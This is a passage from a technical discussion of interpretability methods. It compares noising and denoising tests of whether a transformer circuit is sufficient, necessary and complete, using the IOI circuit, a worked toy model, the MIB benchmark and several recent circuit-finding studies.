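Each Y here is an average over prompt pairs. Y_all is the score on the clean prompt when the experimenter noises every candidate component, that is, every one that could have been in the circuit. If the candidates include everything through which changing the prompt can affect the output, Y_all equals Y(x′). Faithfulness is then PDE_R / TE and kill is TIE_C / TE, and both should be near 1. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, only attention heads are candidates, so the embeddings and MLPs still process the clean prompt and Y_all may differ from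 Y(x′).

Kill is complementary to what Gross labels "direct effect necessary", since TIE_C / TE = 1 − PDE_C / TE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added Kill because faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, even if the intact model hardly depends on that circuit. Both are noising metrics, so neither involves restoring clean values on a corrupted prompt.

### Two tests of sufficiency, two different states of the model

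Two runs that overwrite different sets put the model in different states. The formulas for the scores don't show this because they include only the set that the experimenter fixed. Writing out the values of both sets shows the difference.

| Experiment | Values in the circuit | Values in the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Noise R | C(x, R(x′)) | R(x′) |
| Denoise C | C(x) | R(x′, C(x)) |
| Noise C | C(x′) | R(x, C(x′)) |
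| Denoise R | C(x′, R(x)) | R(x) |

C(x, R(x′)) denotes the values the circuit computes when it receives the clean prompt but corrupted values from every component outside it. C(x) denotes the circuit's values in a clean run of the whole model. The expressions for R work the same way.

In noise R, the circuit has to compute everything from the prompt onwards without useful information from the rest of the model. In denoise C, the experimenter sets the circuit's activations to their values from a run in which the whole model was working normally, then lets the rest of the model process them. The circuit therefore gets two kinds of help in denoise C that it doesn't get in noise R.

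C(x) already includes the contribution of upstream components in R that feed the circuit. If researchers had claimed that the three name movers were the entire IOI circuit, restoring them would also restore the S-inhibition heads' effect on them, while noising everything else would remove that effect.

Components in R that read the circuit's output can help it downstream. Denoising C lets them recompute and pass the restored signal to the logits, whereas noising R fixes them at their corrupted values, so they can't pass it on.

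The difference between the two scores splits exactly into these parts. Let f(c, r) be the output when the circuit has the values c and the complement has the values r, and suppose that the changed words can affect the output only through C and R. Comparing both experiments with a fifth run, in which the experimenter fixes the circuit at C(x) and the complement at R(x′), gives

denoise C − noise R = upstream help + downstream help

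upstream help = f(C(x), R(x′)) − f(C(x, R(x′)), R(x′))

downstream help = f(C(x), R(x′, C(x))) − f(C(x), R(x′))

If no component of R feeds the circuit or reads from it, both terms are zero and the experiments agree. This is rare in a transformer, because each component reads from a residual stream that all earlier components have written to.

Miller and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of where the clean signal can travel. When the experimenter restores C on a corrupted prompt, the clean signal can also flow through edges outside the circuit. When the experimenter fills the complement with corrupted values on a clean prompt, the signal can flow only through the circuit, provided the experimenter overwrites every edge outside it. Wang and colleagues drew the IOI circuit as a graph with specific edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves open all connections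 between the circuit's heads, including those the graph omits. They also did not ablate the MLPs, so some of the signal could pass through them.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how much the two experiments can differ. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring "Prize" back, because the head had already copied "Nobel" in the clean run. If a researcher concluded that the neuron was the whole circuit and noised everything else, the head would copy a random word and the neuron would no longer receive "Nobel".

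Heimersheim and Nanda make the same comparison with paths. Restoring the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to recover the answer. To keep the answer while noising everything else, the path from the head to the neuron must be left intact too. They conclude that denoising a cross-section of the circuit is enough to recover the answer, but that the full circuit must be left intact when everything else is noised.

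The point about cross-sections applies whenever every route from the changed words to the logits runs through some component of C. Fixing C at its clean values then gives a score of exactly Y(x), because no difference between the prompts can get past C, and fixing it at its corrupted values gives exactly Y(x′) for the same reason. Such a set gets perfect scores on denoise C and noise C, no matter how much of the computation it leaves out. In any transformer, the residual stream at the last word, after the final layer, is such a set for any behaviour that consists of predicting the next word. Restoring it brings back the right answer without revealing how the model computed it. A researcher who overwrites only the circuit therefore can't discover that its upstream half is missing.

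Noise R is not simply a stricter version of denoise C, because either kind of help can be negative. A component in R that dampens the circuit's output will do so only in denoise C, because it can't react to the circuit in noise R. Corrupted values in R can also activate components inside the circuit that do nothing in a normal run, and in noise R whatever they produce counts as the circuit's output. Noise R is the better test of the claim that the circuit can compute the answer from the prompt by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for confirming a proposed circuit, using prompt pairs varied enough to change everything the circuit is supposed to track. Denoise C is a good test of the weaker claim that the circuit's values carry enough information for the rest of the model to produce the answer.

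### Two tests of necessity

Noise C and denoise R both put corrupted information in the circuit and clean information outside it, but they too put the model in different states.

In noise C, the circuit has the values C(x′), and the complement computes R(x, C(x′)) from those values and the clean prompt. Components of R that normally pass on the circuit's signal now pass on a corrupted one. Components that can compute the answer another way can still do so, even if they were inactive before. The score measures how well the model performs without the circuit's information, after any compensation by the complement.

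Denoise R sets the complement to its values R(x) from a clean run. The circuit was working in that run, so any component of R that reads from the circuit already carries its results. Inserting R(x) can therefore restore the answer even though the circuit itself is not given the clean prompt. Components of R upstream of the circuit can also restore the answer, because the circuit recomputes from their clean signals and may then do its usual job on a prompt on which it should have failed. A backup that was idle in the clean run stays idle, however, because the experimenter has fixed it in that state.

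A fifth run separates these influences here too. This time the experimenter fixes the circuit at C(x′) and the complement at R(x):

noise C − denoise R = reaction of R − revival of C

reaction of R = f(C(x′), R(x, C(x′))) − f(C(x′), R(x))

revival of C = f(C(x′, R(x)), R(x)) − f(C(x′), R(x))

The reaction of R is positive when other components compensate for the loss of the circuit, and negative when they only passed on its signal. The revival of C is positive when clean components upstream make the circuit work again.

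Because of these differences, a bad result means something different in each experiment. If much of the behaviour survives noise C, the model can reach the answer by a route that doesn't depend on the circuit's information, whether or not it normally uses that route. If much of the behaviour comes back in denoise R, the researchers have probably left out part of the mechanism, which may lie before, after or alongside the circuit. A good result in denoise R shows that the rest of the model, in its state on a clean prompt, doesn't contain enough to produce the answer, which is a weaker finding than that the model would fail without the circuit.

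The difference between necessity and sufficiency also depends on the corrupted prompt. Swapping the roles of the two prompts turns a run of denoise R into a run of noise R. There is no reason to swap with ABC prompts, because they have no right answer. But Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompts are also IOI prompts, with "John" as the right answer, so a run that tests whether the circuit is necessary for "Mary" also tests whether it is sufficient for "John". If the data include every pair in both orders, and each score is expressed as a share of the total effect, the average necessity score from denoise R must equal the average sufficiency score from noise R. The same holds for noise C and denoise C, so with such prompts there are two distinct experiments instead of four.

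### A worked example

The following example uses a hypothetical model with three components, P, Q and K. Its prompt carries a signal s, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

P = s

Q = P

K = s(1 − Q)

Y = Q + 0.7K

P reads the signal from the prompt. Q copies P and writes the answer to the output. K is a backup that also reads the prompt, but it writes only when Q writes nothing, and at 70% strength. P corresponds very roughly to the S-inhibition heads, Q to a name mover and K to a backup name mover.

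On the clean prompt, P and Q are 1 and K is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the output is 1. On the corrupted prompt, P and Q are 0 and K is 0 × (1 − 0) = 0, so the output is 0. The total effect is 1, so each score below is also a share of the total effect. Because K is 0 on both prompts, someone who observed only ordinary runs would not notice it.

| Proposed circuit | Noise R | Denoise C | Noise C | Denoise R |
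|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {P, Q} | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| {Q} | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| {P} | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| {K} | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {P, Q, K} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The set C = {P, Q} is the route that the signal takes in a normal run, and its complement R contains only K. Noising R fixes K at its corrupted value of 0, which is also its clean value, so P and Q carry the signal and the output is 1. Denoising C sets P and Q to 1 on the corrupted prompt. K computes 0 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the output is again 1. Noising C sets P and Q to 0 on the clean prompt. K still receives s = 1, but Q is now 0, so K computes 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and the output is 0.7. Denoising R gives K its clean value of 0 on the corrupted prompt, where P and Q are also 0, so the output is 0.

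The two tests of necessity give different results for a circuit that is correct in every detail of the normal computation. Noise C makes the circuit look only 30% necessary, because K compensates. Denoise R makes it look completely necessary, because it keeps K inactive, as it is on a clean prompt. In the split given above, the reaction of R is 0.7 and the revival of C is 0.

Now suppose a researcher finds only Q, so the complement is P and K. Noising R sets P and K to 0, Q copies the 0 from P, and the output is 0. Denoising C sets Q to 1 on the corrupted prompt, K stays at 0 because s is 0, and the output is 1. The entire gap between these two outputs is upstream help, because the 1 that the researcher inserts in Q came from P. Noising C sets Q to 0 on the clean prompt, K computes 1, and the output is 0.7, just as for {P, Q}. Denoising R sets P to 1 and K to 0 on the corrupted prompt. Q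 then recomputes by copying the 1 from P, and the output is 1, so a clean upstream component has revived the circuit.

The two experiments that overwrite the circuit give 1 and 0.7 for both {Q} and {P, Q}, so a researcher who ran only those two could not tell half of the route from the complete route. Overwriting the complement distinguishes them, because noise R gives 0 for {Q} and 1 for {P, Q}, while denoise R gives 1 for {Q} and 0 for {P, Q}.

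The set {P} has the same four scores as {Q} for different reasons. When the researcher restores P on the corrupted prompt, Q uses P's value to produce the answer, which is downstream help. When the researcher noises everything except P, the signal stops at P because Q is held at 0. In noise C, setting P to 0 turns Q off and K on. In denoise R, P is 0, but Q has the value it computed from P in the clean run, so the output is 1.

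K alone shows how noise R can overstate a circuit's contribution. Noising its complement, P and Q, silences Q, K then computes 1, and the output is 0.7. The most widely used measure of faithfulness therefore rates K as 70% faithful, even though K contributes nothing to the behaviour in a normal run. The other three experiments all count against K, since restoring it to its clean value of 0 recovers none of the behaviour, noising it leaves the output unchanged, and restoring P and Q without it recovers all of the behaviour.

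For the whole model, {P, Q, K}, the complement R is empty, so noising R on the clean prompt leaves the output at 1, and denoising R on the corrupted prompt leaves it at 0. Restoring all three components on the corrupted prompt sets Q to 1 and K to 0, for an output of 1. Noising all three on the clean prompt sets them and the output to 0, because K can't react when the experimenter has fixed its value.

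In this example, no set smaller than {P, Q, K} meets all four targets. Adding K to {P, Q} is the only way to bring noise C down to 0, so researchers who want to meet all four must include K even though it is inactive on both prompts. Researchers who want to describe only what the model does on a clean prompt would leave K out and accept a noise C of 0.7.

If the circuit C is the whole model, including the embeddings and MLPs, it meets all four targets for any network, behaviour and pair of prompts. Nothing is outside C, so noise R and denoise R are ordinary runs, and noise C and denoise C replace one complete run with another. Perfect scores are therefore informative only when the circuit is much smaller than the model.

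## What shows that a circuit is sufficient?

Most researchers who claim that a circuit is sufficient ablate everything outside it on clean prompts and check that the behaviour survives. Others restore the circuit's clean activations on corrupted prompts and check that the behaviour returns. Both groups usually report a score on which 1 is the full model's behaviour, but a score of 0.87 from one procedure is not equivalent to 0.87 from the other.

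### From a difference to a ratio

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit with a simple difference. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference over IOI prompts, and F(C) the average when only the circuit's heads keep their normal outputs. They called the circuit faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The result was 0.46. Since F(M) was 3.56, the loss was 13%, and the 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference, a figure that later work has challenged because it changes with the method of ablation.

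The difference is the absolute value of TIE_R, with mean ablation in place of noising, so a circuit that scores 0.46 too high gets the same result as one that scores 0.46 too low. Because the averaging comes before the subtraction, errors on individual prompts can also cancel. A circuit that scored 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half would get a perfect 0.

A raw difference is hard to compare across tasks. A loss of 0.46 is modest when the model scores 3.56 and severe when it scores 0.6. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared circuits for six tasks, some scored in logits and others in probabilities, so they put every circuit on a common scale:

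faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b and b′ are the full model's clean and corrupted scores, and m is its clean score with the complement noised, so the ratio is the share recovered, PDE_R / TE, or equally 1 − TIE_R / TE. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a ratio of the same form,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(∅) is the score with every candidate component ablated. It equals b′ if the ablation inserts corrupted values and the candidates include every edge of the model, but can differ otherwise.

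In the IOI example, the same shortfall of 0.46 logits gives different ratios depending on the baseline. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10. For illustration, the cases below keep both scores fixed and vary the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the ratio is 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. If the corrupted prompts made "John" the right answer and the model preferred it just as strongly, the baseline would be −3.56 and the ratio would be (3.10 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56) = 0.94. If the ablation left some information in place and the baseline were 1.5, the ratio would be 1.60 / 2.06 = 0.78.

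### How the test treats a missing part

Hanna and colleagues defined their circuits by edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them in their graph, and they looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. To test a circuit they ran the model on the clean prompt and built the input to each node v as a sum over the nodes u that feed it:

input to v = Σ [i · z_u + (1 − i) · z′_u]

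The indicator i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The output of u is z′_u on the corrupted prompt and z_u in the current run, where u may itself have received partly corrupted input. The circuit's edges therefore carry only what the circuit has computed so far.

This makes the test sensitive to gaps near the input. One of the six tasks was subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". Hanna and colleagues found circuits for it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much noising each edge would change the score, without a separate run for every edge. The EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because many of the chosen heads had no incoming edge in the circuit, so they received only corrupted input and contributed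 nothing. When Hanna and colleagues pruned such heads, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges.

The other methods in the comparison avoided the problem by giving a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which this task requires. One of them was EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' improvement on EAP, which averages the gradients over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. On IOI, however, with the logit difference as the score, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by actually patching each edge soon passed 0.8.

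Earlier studies often judged a circuit-finding method by how many components its circuits shared with one researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues concluded that this overlap is a poor substitute for testing the circuit itself, because two circuits can share most of their nodes and still differ greatly in faithfulness.

### Why 1 is the target and not the minimum

A circuit's score, 1 − TIE_R / TE, is above 1 whenever TIE_R is negative. This happens when the circuit leaves out enough components that lower the score, such as the negative name movers.

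In an invented model, the components act independently and the corrupted score is 0. Some components add 5.0 to the logit difference and others subtract 1.5, so the full model scores 3.5. A circuit with all the helpful components and none of the harmful ones scores 5.0, which is 1.43 times the full model's score. A circuit with all the harmful components but only 3.5 of the 5.0 from the helpful ones scores 2.0, which is 0.57 times the full model's score. Both circuits differ from the full model by 43%. The first circuit does the task better than the full model, which would be useful if the aim were to improve the model. But it doesn't fully explain how the model reaches 3.5, because it omits the harmful components, which change the score by 43%.

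A circuit can also score exactly 1 while missing both helpful and harmful components. If it omits 1.5 of the helpful contribution and all of the harmful contribution, it scores 3.5 / 3.5 = 1.00.

How researchers choose edges largely determines which error they make. Hanna and colleagues note that selecting the edges with the highest signed scores would give a better-performing circuit but discard components that matter because of their negative effect, so they ranked edges by absolute score. Nikankin and colleagues, one of the teams in the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, combined the two approaches. They filled a fixed proportion of the circuit with the edges that had the most positive scores and the rest with those that had the largest scores of either sign. They also re-estimated the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable.

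### One number for a whole range of sizes

A search method normally gives every edge a score, and researchers get a small or a large circuit depending on where they set the cut-off. To compare methods without choosing one cut-off, *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, uses the ratio from Marks and colleagues at many circuit sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, then

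CPR = area under f(k)

CMD = area between f(k) and 1

CPR is the integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD is the integrated circuit-model distance, and 0 is best. The benchmark computes both from nine circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the edges. It sets the complement of each circuit to its values on a counterfactual prompt, so both metrics summarise noise R.

The *MIB* project page explains that it uses two metrics, CPR and CMD, because researchers use the word "circuit" in two ways. Some mean the part of the model responsible for performing the task well, which CPR suits. Others mean the smallest part that replicates the model's behaviour, including its failures, which requires CMD. For example, if one method's circuits score 0.6, 1.4 and 1.3 at three equally spaced sizes, their average is 1.10 and their average distance from 1 is 0.37. If another method's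 circuits score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 at the same sizes, the figures are 0.97 and 0.03. The first method does better on CPR, which rewards a higher average, and the second does better on CMD, which rewards a smaller distance from 1. CMD is the relevant metric for a claim that the circuit accounts for what the model does.

The 2025 shared task extended the benchmark into a competition, and its *Findings* report results on a private test set. The table shows results for the EAP-IG variant that blends inputs and for circuits with randomly scored edges, along with the best CMD that any method achieved.

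| Task and model | CMD, random edges | CMD, EAP-IG | Lowest CMD | CPR, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 3.20 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice about colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 1.05 |
| Harder school science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

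Existing methods get nearly the best possible scores on IOI and arithmetic, but have more room to improve on the question-answering tasks. *Findings* credits the strongest CPR scores to a hybrid ensemble by Mondorf and colleagues, which averages the edge scores of four methods and reached 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small. In their own paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), they also claim the best overall CMD, which is true at most on average. Their mean CMD over the three combinations of model and task they entered was 0.03, the same as one of the benchmark's EAP-IG baselines, and other methods did slightly better on some combinations.

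The CPR and CMD entries for Gemma-2 on IOI cannot describe the same circuits. CPR is the average height of the curve, and CMD is its average distance from 1. A CPR of 3.20 therefore requires a CMD of at least 2.20, but the reported CMD is 0.04. The two entries probably differ because the edges were ranked differently, a choice that Hanna and colleagues describe. Ranking edges by signed score for CPR leaves out the harmful ones, while ranking them by absolute score for CMD keeps them. On average, the circuits behind the CPR figure favor the right name more than three times as strongly as the model does.

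A method can also have a low CMD even if its small circuits recover little, because the benchmark appears to measure circuit size on a linear scale. If a random circuit recovered nothing up to half the edges and then rose in a straight line to 1 at the full model, the area would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is almost exactly what random edges score. On a linear scale, sizes below 2% of the edges account for only 0.02 of the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 2% and matched the model perfectly above it would therefore have a CMD of about 0.02, as good as the best result for GPT-2 small. Yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, since larger ones are hard to interpret. EAP-IG's low CMD on IOI is therefore compatible with their finding that its small circuits levelled off at 0.6.

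The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, which makes it possible to measure how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one. EAP with mean ablation does so 78% of the time and the EAP-IG variant in the table 71%, although EAP with mean ablation has a far worse CMD (0.29) on IOI in GPT-2 small. Because these results come from different models, they only hint that the method with the more faithful circuits may not be better at finding the right edges.

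More recent results confirm that CPR rewards overshooting. In October 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner, their own method for finding circuits, with Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method. On the benchmark's public test set, JuntaLearner scored better on CMD and worse on CPR. They then split the area under each faithfulness curve into the parts below and above 1, and found that most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR came from the part above 1. They had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with the two curves can repeat the calculation.

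### Restoring the circuit

A restoration test uses a formula of the same shape:

(Y(x′, C(x)) − Y(x′)) / (Y(x) − Y(x′)) = PIE_C / TE

Only the run in the numerator is different, but this changes how large a circuit must be to reach a score of 1. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring the neuron alone is enough to recover the prediction "Prize" on a prompt of two random words, even though the mechanism also includes the two word embeddings and the head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".

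Restoring the head alone fails because the neuron needs both words. The head delivers "Nobel" to the second position, but the word there is still random. Restoring the embedding of "Peace" alone fails because "Nobel" is then missing. A researcher who restored one component at a time would therefore report only the neuron, while one who noised one component at a time on the clean prompt would find all the components.

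Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two more corrupted prompts, each changing only one of the words. Working through them shows that the set of sufficient parts depends on the corruption.

| Corrupted prompt | Restore the head | Restore the "Peace" embedding | Restore the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | No "Prize" | No "Prize" | "Prize" returns |
| Random word, then "Peace" | "Prize" returns | No "Prize" | "Prize" returns |
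| "Nobel", then random word | No "Prize" | "Prize" returns | "Prize" returns |

If only "Nobel" has changed, the head is sufficient, because the prompt still contains "Peace". If only "Peace" has changed, the head's output is the same on both prompts, so restoring it has no effect. The neuron is sufficient in every row because all of the relevant information passes through it.

Other sets also pass the test. On the prompt of two random words, restoring both the head and the "Peace" embedding brings "Prize" back, because the neuron then receives the same input as in the clean run. Restoring the embeddings of both words also brings it back. Each of these sets is a cross-section of the circuit. The set with the head and the "Peace" embedding shares no members with the set that contains only the neuron, yet both score 1. Two research teams could each report a different one of these two sets as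 "the sufficient circuit" without making a mistake in the experiment.

Restoration works well for finding which position in the prompt holds information at a given layer. An experimenter can restore one layer after another and see the sufficient position move from the changed words to the end of the prompt.

### Two sufficiency results from 2026

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits made of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP expands its input vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the size of the residual stream. The neurons are the entries of the longer vector. The task was again subject-verb agreement. They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of prompts per template for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The score was the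 logit difference between the two forms of the verb.

Arora and colleagues ablated the complement by running the model on clean prompts and setting every neuron outside the circuit to its average over a dataset. This is the same test as noise R, with averages in place of corrupted values. They normalised the result as Marks and colleagues do. Their preferred attribution method, RelP, estimates each neuron's effect from a single backward pass through a linearised copy of the model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and Arora and colleagues counted the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two nodes, so the circuit is a tiny fraction of the candidates.

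The candidates in this experiment were MLP neurons, however, and the attention heads kept running on whatever input they received, even in the baseline m(∅). A score near 1 therefore means that 200 neurons account for nearly everything the MLP neurons contribute to the choice of verb form, and other components may contribute too. The size of a sufficient circuit also depends on the unit tested. When Arora and colleagues used the entries of the MLPs' output vectors as nodes, as earlier studies had done, they needed circuits about 100 times larger. When they started from the top 1,000 neurons and tested edges instead, their best method needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness.

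Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between a living agent and an inanimate cause. The Prompt "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a noun such as "officer", while the corrupted prompt, "The victim was blinded by the", should be followed by an inanimate noun. The score was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns. The researchers ranked edges with EAP-IG in four models and reported the smallest circuit in their sweep that reached 85% faithfulness.

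| Model | Edge groups in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 |

Each edge group combines all the low-level edges between two components. The Qwen circuit contains 1.74% of its model's groups, and the other circuits contain between 7% and 13% of theirs. The sweep tried only certain sizes, with widening gaps between them, so the true minimum may be smaller, particularly for Llama, whose circuit exceeded the threshold by seven points.

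Punzo and colleagues describe running the restoration test, in which they patched the circuit's edges from the clean run into a run on the corrupted prompt. But they also write that they follow the experimental design of Hanna and colleagues, who did the reverse, and elsewhere they speak of "retaining" edges, which fits complement ablation better. The published formula is the same for both tests, so it doesn't show which one they ran. If they did restore the circuit, the scores show that these edges carry enough clean information for the rest of the model to do the task, but the circuits may lack parts that come earlier in the computation.

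The result is otherwise well controlled. Random sets with as many edges recovered almost nothing, scoring 86 to 94 percentage points below the real circuits, so size alone doesn't explain the scores. Three searches on different samples found largely the same edges. However, Punzo and colleagues calculated the ratio for each pair of prompts and then averaged the ratios, so a pair that the model barely distinguishes can distort the mean. In one of their examples, Qwen's clean and corrupted scores differ by only 0.053, so a change of 0.05 in the patched score would shift that pair's faithfulness by 0.94. Such pairs are rare, with only 46 of Qwen's 3,800 test pairs having a difference of 0.5 or less.

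The 85% threshold is a convention that Punzo and colleagues took from Hanna and colleagues, and the theory gives no reason to prefer it to other values. Meeting it is also evidence only about the prompts and answers tested. When Punzo and colleagues kept the prompts almost unchanged but scored names of people and things instead of common nouns, faithfulness fell from 0.86 to 0.53 for the GPT-2 circuit and from 0.86 to 0.60 for the Qwen circuit, but barely changed for the Llama circuit, from 0.92 to 0.91. They had also discarded every pair on which the model failed, at least half of the pairs for each model, so the circuits don't explain those failures.

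### What a sufficiency score licenses

A score near 1 with the complement ablated supports the claim that, on prompts like those in the test, the circuit can produce the model's usual preference when the rest of the model carries no information about how the clean and corrupted prompts differ. The rest of the model still carries everything the two prompts share. In the agreement task, for example, components outside the circuit may supply the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit's 200 neurons need only supply whether it is singular or plural.

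A sufficiency score, whether from ablation or from restoration, does not by itself show that the intact model depends on the circuit. The one exception is when the circuit C and its complement R do not influence each other and their contributions add up, so that Y = a + b, with a from C and b from R. Let Δa and Δb be the changes in the two contributions between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Noising R gives a score of Δa / (Δa + Δb), and noising C gives Δb / (Δa + Δb). Because the two scores sum to 1, noising a perfectly sufficient circuit would give a score of 0, and a single experiment would establish both sufficiency and necessity.

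The inference fails when the parts can substitute for each other, as the inputs of an OR gate can. If A and B are two such parts, {A} and {B} are each a perfect circuit by both tests of sufficiency, yet noising either one alone would not reduce the model's performance.

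## What shows that a circuit is necessary?

A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, so to show that a model depends on the circuit, researchers have to test the model without the working circuit. They usually ablate the circuit on clean prompts (noise C is one version) and check that the behaviour collapses. They could also restore everything outside the circuit on corrupted prompts (denoise R) and check that the behaviour stays absent, but this seems to be rare.

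### What a collapse shows

If noising the circuit lowers the score to its corrupted level, the rest of the model can't produce the answer from the clean prompt without the circuit's information. The behaviour therefore depends on something in the circuit. The circuit may not be specific to this behaviour, however, because the ablation may have broken parts that the model uses for everything.

In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer, MLP0, isn't part of the IOI circuit. But when Wang and colleagues knocked it out, the logit difference changed sign, so the model preferred "John" to "Mary". MLP0 would therefore easily pass the ablation test if it were proposed as the entire IOI circuit. No other MLP mattered much individually, although knocking out all the later ones together took the logit difference to −1.1. MLP0 processes every word of every prompt before it reaches most other components, so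 losing MLP0 probably damages many tasks besides IOI.

Such shared machinery can be very small. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for a sparse set of parameters that makes bigram predictions, which predict each next token from the current token alone. They trained a mask over the frozen parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters, and set everything outside the mask to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters (not counting embeddings) were enough to produce negative log-probabilities that had a correlation of 0.959 with those of true bigram predictions. The first MLP layer held more of these parameters than any other layer.

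Chang and Bergen then removed the bigram parameters from the full models and measured the loss on ordinary web text. This hurt the models about as much as removing a slightly larger set of parameters trained to preserve the model's own predictions, and the models produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token. A proposed circuit for arithmetic, agreement or IOI would look necessary if it happened to include these bigram parameters.

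Comparing the circuit with a random set of the same size doesn't expose this problem. When Chang and Bergen removed random parameters with the same distribution over the model, the loss hardly changed, so the bigram parameters would pass that control too. Running the ablated model on unrelated tasks is more informative. Noising with a closely matched prompt also helps, because values that are the same on both prompts don't change. Later layers then receive MLP0's output for a sensible sentence with one or two words changed, whereas zero ablation removes that output entirely.

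Ablation can also make a circuit that the model normally uses look unnecessary, because other components, such as the backup name movers, can compensate for the ablated ones.

### Necessity, completeness and minimality

Chang and Bergen call a circuit necessary if ablating it in the full model changes the target behaviour, and sufficient if adding it to a minimal circuit that researchers already understand produces the behaviour. A circuit that is the only one to perform some step of a task is necessary but not sufficient, while one of several circuits that can each perform the whole task is sufficient but not necessary. Chang and Bergen treat completeness separately. For example, if P feeds Q and Q writes the answer, {Q} is necessary because ablating it changes the answer, but it is incomplete because it leaves out P.

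Wang and colleagues introduced their completeness criterion with a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and combines their results with an OR. C₁ alone is faithful, but they wanted an explanation to include both, since the model uses both. They therefore required that for every subset K of the circuit C, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. F is the average logit difference, C \ K is the circuit without K, and M \ K is the whole model without K. In other words, damaging the circuit and the model in the same way should leave them with similar scores. If C is C₁ and K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model still has C₂ and performs the task. The score is then large, which shows that C₁ is incomplete.

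Two special cases link this criterion to the earlier tests. If K is empty, the score is |F(C) − F(M)|, the faithfulness difference of 0.46 for the IOI circuit. If K is the whole circuit, the score compares the model without the circuit to the model with every head ablated, which is a circuit ablation test. So a circuit that met the criterion exactly would be sufficient and necessary, provided the model fails the task when every head is ablated. A circuit can be necessary without being complete, and {Q} is an example.

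The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test one by one, so Wang and colleagues searched for failures in three ways. They drew 10 subsets at random, removed whole classes such as the name movers, and ran 10 greedy searches that built up K one node at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and the classes gave small scores. The greedy searches found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation. Since a greedy search can miss the worst case, the true maximum may be higher.

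Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler, "naive" circuit without the backup name movers, the negative name movers and the fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness difference was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. But when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the model performed much better than the naive circuit, because the model still had components that could take over. Adding the backups and the other heads therefore made the circuit more complete but less faithful. Both circuits failed about equally badly under the greedy search, so neither was complete, and only the milder removals showed that the full circuit was closer.

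Arora and colleagues, following Marks and colleagues, use "completeness" for a single number:

completeness = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

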